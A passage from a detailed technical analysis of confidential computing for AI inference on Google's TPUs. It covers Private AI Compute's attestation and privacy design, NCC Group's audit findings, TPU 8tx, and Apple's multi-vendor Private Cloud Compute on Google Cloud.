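Much less is public about the software below the virtual machine. Google Cloud's hypervisor uses KVM, the open-source virtualisation code in Linux. KVM needs a companion program to imitate devices such as disks and network cards. Many other operators use the open-source QEMU, but Google said in 2017 that it had written its own program, and it has not published the source. The host also runs Google's own build of Linux, whose exact contents are private.

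Google has described some of the other programs on an older generation of TPU hosts. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu et al., 2024) covers the software that managed supercomputers of 4,096 TPU v4 chips. A background program called healthd watched the chips and their connections, and Borg could move a job if healthd reported a serious fault. Google also tested machines before a job started on them. A library called libtpunet configured the routes between chips, and a separate service controlled the optical switches that joined racks.

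Google has introduced several generations of TPU since v4, so the names and duties of these programs may have changed, but the general arrangement seems to have survived. Gupta and Krishnan write that if a rack of Ironwood chips fails, a "fabric manager" sets the optical switches to bypass it and connect a spare.

These programs were designed to keep large training jobs running, but they also matter for security. A monitoring program on the host needs enough access to examine the hardware. The fabric manager controls which chips can exchange data directly. If an attacker used it to attach the wrong rack to a customer's group, every machine in the group could still pass attestation, because none of their firmware would have changed. Google hasn't described what protections the links have, so it's unclear whether the wrong rack could then read anything.

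Google has published least about the firmware. Ironwood has hardware for reporting firmware measurements, so it evidently runs firmware. Google publishes neither the source nor a separate binary, so outsiders can't tell how large the firmware is, unless some of it is packed inside libtpu. Slightly more is public about the management controller, because Google contributes to OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for these devices. OpenBMC shows the kind of software Google may use, but not what is installed on a TPU host.

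### How many companies are involved

People sometimes describe a TPU server as a single-vendor system. Google designs the most important parts, but several other companies contribute to every machine.

- **Host processors:** Hosts up to Ironwood use x86 processors, which come from Intel or AMD. Servers with the TPU 8i use Google's Axion, whose cores are based on designs licensed from Arm.
- **Memory:** Each Ironwood chip has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Google doesn't make memory, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce this kind in large quantities.
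- **Chip design partners:** Broadcom has long helped Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a factory can make, and MediaTek has reportedly joined it for some recent ones.
- **Fabrication:** TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips.

These companies have different amounts of power over a finished server. Intel and AMD sign microcode updates, so they can change how their processors behave years after selling them. TSMC could in theory alter a chip while making it, but it has no way to update the chip later. A memory maker has even less influence, although its parts hold weights and prompts. Arm supplies a design and doesn't need any keys to the finished processor.

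Google is becoming the only company able to change a TPU server after installation, and the move to Axion brings it much closer to that. Google still has to trust its manufacturers, as does every chip designer without its own factory.

The public libtpu release did not yet support this change as of version 0.0.52. All seven of its files are for x86-64 processors, and an Axion host would need an Arm version. Google Cloud still listed the TPU 8i and its training counterpart, the TPU 8t, as "coming soon" in August 2026, so an Arm version may later be released through the same channel or another one.

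Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips and is buying about 400,000 of them outright. If a customer runs purchased TPUs in a data centre outside Google's control, Google's limits on its own employees, its approval rules and its checks before each job may not apply. The customer would have physical control of the boards and could inspect them. There is no sign that buyers also get the source code of libtpu or the firmware, though a private contract could include it.

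### Whether the trusted base is smaller

For the open parts, anyone can count lines of code. For most of the closed parts there is nothing to count.

| Part | Public figure | Why it says little about the total |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor's main files for TPU devices (2024) | 222 lines for TPU v4, 480 for v5 and later | They forward calls to the driver and don't include the driver |
| One XLA optimisation pass | Nearly 10,000 lines | Toulme's program went through 71 passes before the closed half |
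| TorchTPU | About 450 supported PyTorch operations | Operations vary greatly in size |
| libtpu | 137.1 megabytes per file | The file is a compressed binary |
| TPU firmware, management firmware, Google's hypervisor software | None | |

The 137-megabyte size of libtpu is mainly evidence that there is a lot of closed code between a customer's model and the chip. It isn't a fair argument against Google's phrase about a "minimal" trusted base, which referred to Titan and has nothing to do with libtpu. The library also contains a complete compiler, and compiled code can be far larger than its source.

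A published line count can mislead even when the code is open. The Debian project, which distributes Linux software, displays a count beside gVisor's source that includes about 3,400 lines of assembly language and 1,200 of C but leaves out Go, the language used for almost all of gVisor's code.

No public figure shows that a TPU host has less code in its trusted base than a comparable server with Nvidia chips. It may still be true. Basile and colleagues describe the TPU's main cores as single-threaded units for matrix arithmetic, and Toulme explains that the compiler determines in advance which instructions can run together, so the chip doesn't have to. A simpler chip may well need less firmware, but much of the complexity moves into the compiler, whose hardware-specific half is closed.

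Other measures support the claim better. Fewer companies can change an Axion-based TPU host than could change an x86 one, and since TPU v5 there has probably been less closed driver code in the kernel. gVisor maintains proxies for both TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and the lists of commands they forward are public, so a researcher could compare the two without Google's help. This would measure only how much of each driver a program can reach.

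## Private AI Compute on TPUs and what its auditors could check

In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, a cloud service that runs on some of its physical TPU hosts. It lets Gemini models work on data people might otherwise keep on their phones, such as encrypted messages, audio and the contents of the screen. The first features to use it were on Pixel phones, including one in the Recorder app that summarises transcripts. Google publishes very little about the software on its TPU hosts, but Yagnik (2025) promised in *Private AI Compute* that nobody except the user could access this data, "not even Google".

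Yagnik also wrote that the service runs on "one integrated Google tech stack", so it is a good test of the case for a single owner. The public report by NCC Group, Google's auditor, describes in some detail who can do what inside this TPU-based service.

### From the phone to the TPU

Suppose someone asks Recorder to summarise an interview. NCC Group describes the route such a request takes:

1. The phone proves to a Google server, called the issuance server, that it is a genuine device. It uses certificates that trace back to its manufacturer, and gets a signed token in return.
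2. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google.
3. A front-end server decrypts the request and passes it to an orchestration server, which chooses a TPU host.
4. The TPU host runs Gemini and sends back the summary.
5. Another group of servers checks the summary for copyrighted material and breaches of Google's policies before it goes back to the phone.

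The front-end, orchestration and checking servers are virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a kind of TEE that encrypts each virtual machine's memory.

The token has to show that a real phone sent the request without showing which one, so Google uses a blind RSA signature. In the simplest version, Google publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The phone picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Google the remainder when m × rᵉ is divided by N. Google raises this to the power d. The RSA numbers are chosen so that the result is mᵈ × r, and the phone divides by r to get mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m.

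With toy numbers (N = 33, e = 3, d = 7), a phone with token 5 and random number 2 sends 7. Google returns 28, and the phone halves it to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Google's server handled only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the token when the phone uses it later.

The result is that each party sees only part of the picture:

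| Who | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance server | The phone's certificates and the blinded token | The request |
| Relay company | The phone's internet address and encrypted traffic | What the request contains |
| Front end and TPU host | What the request contains | The phone's address or certificates |

This makes it hard to pick out one person's requests, even for someone who has broken into a server, but it can't hide a name that appears in the interview. The encryption also leaves the length of each message visible, because Google doesn't pad the text, and NCC Group warned that lengths and times might help an observer guess what a message contains.

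### What Google claims for the hardened TPU platform

AMD's protection does not extend to the TPU, so for that part Google built what it calls the hardened TPU platform, or Titanium Intelligence Enclave. In its technical brief, Google says the platform has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". It makes these claims:

- Only attested workloads run on the platform.
- Nobody can open a shell (a command line for running any program they like) or otherwise get administrative access to user data, even in an emergency.
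- Google has hardened the machines against someone physically extracting data.
- Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium.

The ban on shells is stricter than Google's normal rule, which lets one person open a shell alone if Google would otherwise lose access to its own systems. Google showed NCC Group's auditors some evidence for the ban in the form of two lists of permitted administrative commands for the service. The looser list applies during machine setup or repair, and the stricter one replaces it when Private AI Compute is running. According to Google, going back to the looser list requires a fresh installation, so a technician can't use it to read data from a running service. The auditors thought the lists were reasonable but did not test how Google enforces them.

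"Comparable" is vague, though. In an ordinary TEE, the hardware keeps the host's operating system away from the data, even if an attacker controls that operating system. On the TPU platform, according to Google's brief, Titan instead attests the machine up to and including its operating system, and Google removes the ways for people to get in. This suggests that the operating system can still read the data and belongs in the trusted base. If so, a bug in the host's kernel could expose a prompt on the TPU platform but not in an AMD-protected virtual machine. Google may have added hardware isolation that prevents this, but the brief doesn't describe any.

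The brief mentions memory encryption but doesn't specify whether it covers the TPU's high-bandwidth memory. Google says it encrypts traffic between the service's trusted machines, and its diagrams show this encryption on connections that use ALTS, Google's internal protocol, but not on the direct links between TPUs. The brief also doesn't list which firmware on a TPU host Google measures, or explain whether the management controller can reach the TPU.

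These omissions leave very little information for comparing the platform's protection with Nvidia's or AMD's, but they don't show that the platform is weak.

### How the phone decides to trust a server

Two internal Google services decide whether a phone will send its data. Keystore holds cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Borg Prime is the controller that assigns tasks across Google's network. NCC Group explains how they work together:

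1. Google builds the front end's public key into the phone's software or settings. The matching private key stays in Keystore.
2. A front-end server starts in its AMD-protected virtual machine and gets a signed attestation report that identifies its software.
3. The server sends the report to Borg Prime. If Borg Prime accepts the report, it returns a signed token that works for a limited time.
4. The server presents the token to Keystore. Keystore doesn't check the AMD report itself, but if the token is valid, it performs decryption for the server with the private key.
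5. The phone concludes that the server is genuine, because only an approved server can get Keystore to use the key.

The servers behind the front end work similarly, but without Keystore. Each one creates its own key pair when it starts and gets a token from Borg Prime for the public key. When the orchestration server connects to a TPU host, each checks the other's token. A server with a slow clock might accept an expired token, so Google uses cryptography to protect the service that sets the servers' clocks.

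The phone therefore never checks the TPU host's measurements. It trusts the front end because Borg Prime approved it, and it trusts the front end to pass data only to other machines that Borg Prime approved. Google's brief describes "mutual attestation" between the phone and the front end, but it also calls the machines' attestation "internal-facing" and says phones will connect only to servers that can prove they control the right key. Pixel users must rely on Google's assessment of the servers and cannot check the evidence behind it.

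Other services let the user's device do more of the checking. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app whose optional cloud service uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Before the app sends anything, it verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, checks a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and checks the GPU's evidence against Nvidia's keys. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The acceptable values are part of the open-source release on the user's device, so the company can't change them without visibly shipping a new release.

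Most users will never read that release, and they still have to trust AMD and Nvidia. The company is also much smaller than Google and runs a much smaller model. But its example shows that a client can check a server's evidence for itself. A phone can't do the same for a TPU host because Google has not published what the evidence should look like or given outsiders a way to get it.

### What NCC Group examined

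The review ran from April to September 2025, apart from the work on the public report. Ten consultants worked on it remotely, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), and the full report divides up their 100 person-days:

| Phase | Person-days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Architecture of the whole system |
| 2, first stage | 20 | The library that encrypts the phone's connection, and attestation and encryption between servers |
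| 2, second stage | 44 | The relay, the transparency log, limits on outgoing traffic and the front end's source code |
| 3 | 15 | Writing and reviewing the public report |

So the consultants had 64 days for detailed work on individual components. They also examined crash reports and administrative access during the second phase.

NCC Group's architecture review considered how the hardened TPU platform fits into the system. The list of components for detailed review includes the attestation and encryption code that connects the front end to the program that serves the model on the TPU host. NCC Group also checked that program's crash settings and outgoing connections. The list does not include the platform underneath the program, such as TPU firmware, the runtime that operates the chips, or Titan.

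NCC Group also excluded the phone apps, the internal workings of ALTS, and the AMD-based platform that protects the other servers. Leaving out AMD's part seems reasonable, since many other companies use the same processors and researchers can study them. But outsiders can't buy the TPU platform and take it apart, so a professional audit is one of the few ways to test it.

The audit was a much better check on the entry points to the TPU platform than on the platform itself. One could defend Google's choice of scope, since a hundred days is not long for a system this complex and the auditors found the code hard to navigate. It made sense to read all of the front end's source code because the front end faces the internet, and the auditors were impressed by how little it does.

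#### The parts they had to take on trust

The auditors could not inspect some of the evidence directly. They wanted to test whether a crash would save users' data to disk, but they did not have permission to use the relevant internal systems. Google instead crashed the three main programs, including the one that serves the model on TPUs, while sharing its screen with the auditors. None of the programs saved its memory to disk.

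The tool for investigating crashes did show text that the programs had written to their error output. Google said it removes variable text from log messages produced by code that handles user data, leaving only fixed phrases. It admitted that bugs or deliberate changes to the code or settings could defeat this, though it expected review to catch the deliberate changes. NCC Group also had to accept Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data, because checking all the others was not feasible.

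The review of outgoing traffic had a similar problem. The consultants did what they called a "light-touch review" of more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact, looking for any that might receive private data. Some links to documentation were broken, and others led to several possible files, so the consultants picked the most likely one. Google's team told them that the limits on outgoing traffic exist to prevent accidental leaks, and that a malicious program could ignore them.

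### Eleven findings

NCC Group reported 11 findings, none of which it rated high or critical:

| Risk | Number | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3 | Two ways to exhaust the memory of a program that uses the encryption library, and a timing attack that could identify users |
| Low | 4 | A handshake that does not verify its full transcript, misleading documentation, fragile checks on Android phones' keys, and a way for a malicious app to use up a phone's quota |
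| Informational | 4 | Possible cooperation between Google and a relay company, misuse of manufacturers' certificates, reliance on keys inside users' phones, and error output that staff can see after a crash |

The report's summary makes some of these problems look less serious than the table does. It describes the risk from the denial-of-service problems, where an attacker makes a service unavailable, as "Low", but the table rates both problems in the encryption library as medium. The summary rates the timing attack's exploitability as "Low", while the table rates its overall risk as medium. Those two ratings are compatible, because an attack can be hard to carry out and still do serious harm. But a reader who saw only the summary could easily think the auditors had found nothing above low risk.

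The timing attack matters most for privacy. Before sending a request, a phone contacts the issuance server, which identifies the device. If only one phone is using the service then, Google can guess that the next request came from it. This is much harder with many users, but someone who regularly sends very large documents, or always sends two requests together, might still stand out.

Google replied that its large number of users creates enough noise to resist the attack, and NCC Group understood that a further fix was coming. NCC Group still called timing attacks the most prominent remaining risk to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider might carry one out without anyone noticing. The insider would need a privileged position in the network, and would also have to see the contents of the requests to learn what a user had asked.

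The auditors also noticed a fragile function in Oak Session, the open-source library that encrypts the phone's connection. The function should confirm that a successful attestation belongs to the current connection. It checks each attestation result marked as successful, but if there are none, it checks nothing and reports success. NCC Group did not count this as a finding because other code should prevent that situation, but it recommended that the function report a failure instead.

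### What the verdict covers

NCC Group concluded that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders. A rogue administrator who controls the hypervisor on any number of servers would still have to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google has procedures to stop any one person from doing so.

It did not find that request contents are safe from Google as an organisation. Google could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified front end that sent copies of requests elsewhere. In that case, only the relay would still help, by making it harder to tell who sent each request. Google could get around the relay too if Cloudflare or Fastly cooperated, for example under a court order.

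This is hard to reconcile with the promise that "not even Google" can access the data. Within the limits of what the auditors could check, the review supports a weak reading of that promise, that Google's employees can't read data in the normal course of their work. It contradicts the stronger reading, that the company could not read the data if it chose to.

### Is this power unavoidable?

NCC Group defends the design by first noting that whoever designs a chip could give it a hidden way to send out the data it processes. The known ways to avoid trusting the designer are far too slow for AI inference. One is to compute on encrypted data. Another is multi-party computation, in which several companies each work on disguised data and can recover the original only if enough of them cooperate. These methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but NCC Group estimates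 that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. Because Google designs the TPU, its users have to trust Google for now.

This seems right as an argument about what Google *could* do, because publishing every line of its software would not rule out a hidden circuit in a chip.

But NCC Group's own example of how Google might betray its users is Borg Prime issuing a false token, not a hidden circuit. This is possible because Google chose to have Borg Prime verify Google's own servers, which TPUs don't require. If phones checked the front end's AMD report against a public list of approved programs, Google could not use a modified front end without listing it, unless it broke or bypassed AMD's protection.

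Google could still tamper with the TPU host instead, but at least some ways of doing so would be harder. A false token might take minutes to issue and leave evidence only in Google's own records. A hidden circuit would require a new chip design and a production run at TSMC, and would stay in the silicon, where someone could find it. Malicious TPU firmware would probably fall in between. All three would give Google access to the data, but a company under pressure from a government is much more likely to use an easy, secret and reversible method than one that takes years.

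Outside checks on the TPU host will be weaker than checks on a chip from a separate company, because Google also makes Titan and could have it sign a false report. The checks would still have some value. A false report is a signed record that an investigator or whistleblower could later compare with what the machine really ran. Producing one would also take the cooperation of the people who look after Titan's keys, as well as those who run Borg Prime.

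NCC Group recommends regular automated checks that the running programs are the ones Google endorsed. It thinks Google's plans to attest those programs would probably expose even secret cooperation between Google and a relay company. Google has also helped build a more open system for Apple. Apple says outside researchers can verify the privacy of its AI service on Google Cloud, which uses Nvidia's GPUs, and Google says it developed an open-source host stack for the service with Apple.

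So Google's ability to read the data may be unavoidable, but whether outsiders could tell if it did is partly a design choice. NCC Group was judging how well Google had limited the risk of exposure when it wrote that it knew of no "commercially reasonable" protection that Google had failed to adopt. The same report shows that outsiders could not yet check whether those limits were in place.

### What a published digest proves

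Google's main step towards outside checking is a public ledger. Before a Private AI Compute program starts serving users, Google publishes the program's cryptographic hash (its digest). Google also signs a statement endorsing the program and records the endorsement in a transparency log.

If the ledger contains a digest for program A, anyone outside Google who later obtains a copy of A can hash it and confirm that it is the program Google endorsed. If A turned out to record people's prompts, Google could not plausibly deny having approved it. This is especially useful after a leak or in a court case.

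But the digest doesn't reveal what A does, or prove that Google's servers are running A. If Google published the digest of A and then ran program B, nothing in the ledger would look wrong. To catch this, an outsider needs an attestation from the machine.

Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) explains how volunteers check other companies' private AI services. They compare a machine's attestation with fingerprints of public source code. Public logs keep both, so people can later check what ran on a particular day. In November 2025, Google offered outsiders the fingerprints and the log, but not the programs behind the fingerprints or the machines' attestations. Even access to all of these would not guarantee that outsiders find serious flaws, since Miller reports that volunteers have missed some in code they could read.

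NCC Group found that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to do the job properly. It wrote that "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could verify whether parts of the system had been compromised. Even with that access, it ran into several problems:

- **Keys:** Google's instructions did not explain how to confirm that an endorsement came from the right signing key. Someone following them would have accepted an endorsement signed with an attacker's key.
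- **Public log:** The instructions' demonstration skipped an automatic check that each endorsement also appeared in Rekor, a separate public log. Auditors apparently had to check this by hand.
- **Settings:** It was not clear that the log covered every configuration file that could affect security.
- **Checking tool:** A program for listing endorsements repeated whatever text someone gave it. An attacker could use this to display a false message that a program was valid. Google later said it had fixed this.

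Google told the auditors that the process was still in development, and these look like the faults of an unfinished tool. The missing explanation of the keys is the most serious because the rest of the process depends on it. One example in Google's instructions concerned the signing key for the TPU model server, so the log covers at least one program on the TPU platform, though this doesn't show that it covers the firmware and operating system underneath.

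### What Google had delivered by late 2026

In November 2025 Google promised that in later releases it would arrange more audits, make more code and programs available for inspection, and let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. It would also extend its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, to cover Private AI Compute specifically. At the time, Google was contributing to an early proposal for an industry standard.

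The next major announcement came in September 2026, with Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google had published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Set against the earlier promises, that gives a mixed picture:

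| Promise | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts can inspect attestation evidence | Google invited experts to review its verification protocols, and said phones "will be able to" verify the software |
| More audits | Google had published audit results, but Pogorelec does not make clear whether they came from a new audit |
| More code and programs to inspect | Google had published a record of its server software, which is not necessarily the software itself |
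| A wider bug bounty | Pogorelec does not mention one |

Google may have delivered more than this, since a short news article is weak evidence that something has not happened. The public record may also be an extension of the 2025 ledger rather than something new. The most important change would be for phones to check the software themselves, because they would no longer have to rely only on Borg Prime's verdict. Pogorelec describes this as still to come, though, and a check on the front end's software would not necessarily cover the TPU host.

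According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users can't yet fully verify any private AI cloud, including Google's.

#### Adding a memory

The September announcement also changes what an attacker could gain. Until now, Private AI Compute has discarded a user's data at the end of each task, so someone who broke in could not read past requests. Google plans to let the service keep data between sessions and across devices. Its example of what the design could do, which is not a product people can use, is someone looking at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later bringing them up on a laptop.

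Google would keep each user's memory in an encrypted database, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When a model needs the data, the device would open an encrypted connection to a protected area in the cloud. Software there would briefly decrypt the memory, handle the request, save anything new and encrypt the memory again.

This should protect the stored data well. If a government ordered Google to hand over someone's memory while their devices were offline, Google could supply only encrypted data. The protection is weaker during a request, when the cloud has to work with the data in readable form. If a model on a TPU uses the memory, the relevant parts have to reach the TPU, so the user again depends on the hardened TPU platform and on whoever approves its software. A malicious server might now be able to copy months of personal history instead of a single prompt.

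The memory could also make people easier to identify. The tokens and the relay prevent Google from linking requests to each other, but a service with a memory has to find the right database each time the same person returns. Google may have a way to do this without learning who the person is, but Pogorelec does not describe one. This would be a good subject for the next audit.

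## Confidential TPUs for customers and Apple's multi-vendor design on Google Cloud

Private AI Compute is Google's own service, so Google decided how much evidence its users would get. A bank that rents TPUs may want more, and so may Apple, which makes promises to its own users about what happens on Google's machines. In June 2026, Google announced a service for Apple that runs on Nvidia's GPUs. In November, it announced TPU 8tx for customers who rent TPUs. This is its first TPU system for confidential computing, which means running a workload inside a TEE so that the cloud company can't read it.

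### What TPU 8tx protects

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented 8tx on November 9 alongside a system for models that work with very long inputs. Google Cloud says 8tx is for regulated companies and governments that run AI models alongside their most sensitive data.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, Google's training chip. Google changed the network between the chips and, more importantly for security, the host. TPU 8t and TPU 8i hosts use Google's own Axion CPU, while the 8tx host has a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. With Axion, Google was close to being the only company able to change a TPU server after installation. In an 8tx server, AMD also has some of that power because it signs firmware for the CPU.

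Private AI Compute's front-end servers already use a version of AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). SEV normally leaves add-on devices outside the protected area. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* gives AMD's account of how 8tx brings the TPU inside:

1. SEV encrypts the prompts, weights and intermediate data in the host's memory.
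2. The system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration.
3. A TPU that passes the check gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. The data stays encrypted on its way to the TPU, and the hardware isolates it while the TPU works on it.

Without the second step, someone who controlled the host could connect a fake TPU and collect the weights.

Google's description is more general. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google describes a secure enclave in the hardware that isolates data and weights. In *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, says customers need to know that their data stays private "even from the underlying infrastructure". If 8tx achieves this, it protects data better than the hardened TPU platform, where the host's operating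 system can apparently still read a prompt.

A customer would need more detail to know whether it does:

| Question | What Google or AMD has said | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system encrypt host memory? | Yes | Which version of SEV it uses |
| Does it encrypt data in transit? | Yes | Whether this includes the direct links between TPUs |
| What protects the TPU's own memory? | Hardware isolation | Whether the chip also encrypts it |
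| Does anything check the TPU? | Yes, its identity and configuration | Whether the TPU signs a report of its firmware |
| Who judges the result? | | Whether the customer can do it, or only Google |

The links between TPUs matter because a large model's intermediate results cross them. The lack of a promise to encrypt the TPU's memory is less worrying because its high-bandwidth memory sits inside the chip's package, which makes it much harder for a technician to tap than a memory module on the board.

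#### Does the TPU sign its own evidence?

AMD's description resembles TDISP, an industry standard in which a device sends signed measurements of its firmware before a protected virtual machine accepts the device. Ironwood already had PCIe features that let a host request such measurements from a TPU, so a signed report from 8tx would not be surprising. But a system could also check a TPU's identity without giving the customer a report to keep.

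Even with a signed report, customers would still have to trust Google. Google designs the root of trust in its TPUs, and would presumably also issue the certificates and decide which firmware measurements are acceptable. If Google approved malicious TPU firmware, the report could still be genuine. Customers could use AMD's signature to verify the processor and the virtual machine, and perhaps to confirm that the virtual machine had checked the TPU, but AMD has no obvious way of knowing what the TPU's firmware does.

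Google's GPU customers can already do some of this checking. In June, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of a confidential machine that pairs an Nvidia GPU with the same generation of AMD processor as 8tx. One customer said it chose the machine because it needed signed evidence that both the CPU and the GPU were running in a TEE. Google also released open-source software that lets a customer's app check a server's attestation while opening an encrypted connection. The app then encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. A Pixel phone can't yet do this when it sends a request to Private AI Compute.

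Google also lets an Intel service judge some attestations for Confidential Space, a product that lets several organisations analyse their combined data without revealing it to each other or to Google. Customers can now have the service check the environment before it receives their encryption keys. Lugani and Narjala mention no TPU in any of these products. An outside verifier for 8tx would be a real improvement, since Google could not approve a machine that failed the check. But the verifier would still need the TPU's reference values, which would probably come from Google.

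#### Whether customers can use it

Gibson reports that AMD says its processors are "now powering" the hosts of TPU 8tx. Google Cloud still listed the system as "coming soon" in mid-November, so customers can't test it yet. AMD's claim and Google's listing could both be true if Google is running the machines but not yet renting them out. Tom's Hardware noted that Google had given no prices or shipping dates, and TechRadar found that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

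### Why Google used AMD's processor

Google hasn't directly explained why it passed over Axion. TechRadar says the reason is that Google's audited system for confidential computing works only on x86 processors. Google's documentation lists confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors but none on Axion. AMD says Google's security experts have closely reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor. Google would have to do similar work for Axion before it could sell confidential computing on it.

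This is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference. Compatibility with x86 software may also be a reason. AMD mentions it as an advantage of 8tx, and the public release of libtpu ran only on x86 processors as of version 0.0.52.

TechRadar also cites ServeTheHome's explanation that this EPYC generation matches the speed of the TPU's PCIe connection and fits Google's testing schedule for 2027. That explains why Google didn't wait for AMD's next processor, but not why it preferred AMD to Axion. Google has said nothing to suggest it thinks customers would distrust a Google CPU, although some may well prefer to have a second company involved.

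### How Apple's service on Google Cloud works

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced that it would also use Google Cloud for its most demanding AI requests, such as complex reasoning. The models come from a collaboration between the two companies and build on the technology behind Gemini. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe Google's side of the project in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. The machines have Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan chips and Intel CPUs with TDX, which protects virtual machines in much the same way as AMD's SEV.

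Apple says the service has to meet the same five requirements as the original:

- Servers use a person's data only to answer the request and don't keep it.
- Technical measures enforce the promises, so that users don't have to rely on a company policy.
- Nobody has privileged access that could get around these measures, even to fix a fault.
- An attacker can't direct a chosen person's requests to a machine they have compromised.
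- Outside researchers can check that the software matches Apple's promises.

Apple counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as trusted, because someone with privileged access outside the protected virtual machine might still learn something through a side channel. Most companies that use a TEE hope to leave the host's operating system out of the trusted base. By its own reckoning, Apple therefore has a larger trusted base than a customer who relies on the TEE alone. It accepts this and tries to make the whole base open to inspection. Google Cloud is similarly cautious about enclaves and says its architecture takes into account that flaws may be discovered in them while they are in use.

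Apple also tries to limit what an intruder could get. A separate process is the first to read each request's network data, since a malicious message would arrive there first. Apple frequently restarts the software that many users share, which should remove any intruder in it. The keys that prove a server's identity stay in another protected virtual machine that receives no outside input, so someone who breaks into the model server doesn't automatically get them.

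The hardware ledger addresses a different attack, in which someone buys a genuine Intel processor, physically extracts its signing key and uses the key to produce convincing attestations for an unprotected machine. Apple records all the Google Cloud hardware in its service in an append-only ledger, so it can add entries but can't quietly remove or change them. If Apple's systems reject any machine that isn't in the ledger, the stolen key is useless unless the attacker can also get the processor added. Apple says only that the ledger is meant to reduce supply-chain attacks, so the details of this check are an inference.

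### Two checks on the same component

Apple requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors for the software attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised. It hasn't said which components these are or which vendors cover each one. On the host, an obvious pair would be Titan and Intel's processor. Google could make its Titan chips report a false measurement, but that measurement should then conflict with Intel's evidence.

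TPU 8tx also involves two companies, but this doesn't necessarily give the same protection. Suppose that there is a 2% chance in a given year that an attacker can get a false report from any one vendor, and that the two vendors fail independently. These numbers are only for illustration. If both vendors have to vouch for the same component, the attacker needs both to fail:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

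Now suppose AMD vouches only for the CPU and Google only for the TPU. The weights pass through both, so the attacker needs just one vendor to fail:

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396, or about 4%.

The second arrangement is about a hundred times riskier than the first, and nearly twice as risky as having one vendor vouch for everything. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the failures are not fully independent. All the publicly known vendors of Apple's roots of trust are American companies, and one court might be able to give orders to each of them. AMD's processor may also check the TPU more than Google and AMD have described. A customer of 8tx needs to know whether any part of the system that handles readable weights depends on Google alone, and the TPU may be such a part.

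The two-vendor rule could slow down security fixes. When Google finds a flaw in its own fleet, it can write, approve and install the fix by itself. A flaw in an Intel processor on Apple's service may require Intel to write a fix, Google to install it and then Apple to approve it. Apple's users could be exposed for longer, especially if the companies disagree about how urgent the problem is.

Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't change the service and keep receiving users' data without Apple's agreement. This protects users well against Google, but not against Apple, which could approve a malicious version. As with the original service, a transparency log should make such an approval hard to hide.

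### Published code and reproducible builds

In June, Apple promised to publish all the programs that run in the service, provide research tools, and give researchers access to working machines through its bug bounty. It also said it would update its security guide later in the year. The protections were incomplete at the start, and Apple planned to add the rest gradually during a summer preview. It isn't clear how much of this Apple had delivered by early December, so we can't assume that researchers have tested the full design.

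Apple and Google also developed an open-source host stack, the layer that is mostly secret on a TPU host. The project shows that Google can open-source this layer when an important customer insists. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers, but they don't mention TPUs.

Published source code doesn't always let a researcher confirm what a server is running. Suppose a server attests to a program with a certain hash, but a researcher who compiles the source gets a different one. The server might be running a malicious version, or the researcher's compiler might have recorded a different date or arranged the files in another order, and the researcher can't easily tell which. A reproducible build controls such differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. Neither company's announcement mentions reproducible builds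 for the host stack.

One reply is that Apple has promised to publish the compiled programs. A researcher can hash a program, check that the hash matches the server's attestation, and then reverse-engineer it. This works even if nobody can reproduce the build, and it may be more reliable because the researcher is studying the code that runs. A reproducible build also doesn't help with parts whose source Apple keeps private.

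This seems to work well for a small program and less well for a large one. Compiled code lacks the comments and most of the names that help people understand it, so a deliberate flaw is much easier to miss. It would be best to publish the program with enough source and instructions for outsiders to rebuild it. Google's signed build records, which link a program to its source, fall in between, but anyone relying on them has to trust Google's build system.

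### The three designs compared

A confidential AI system may protect users' data, the model's weights or both, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Apple promises to protect users' data, while Google advertises 8tx for both. The table therefore shows who could expose a user's prompt, a risk in all three systems.

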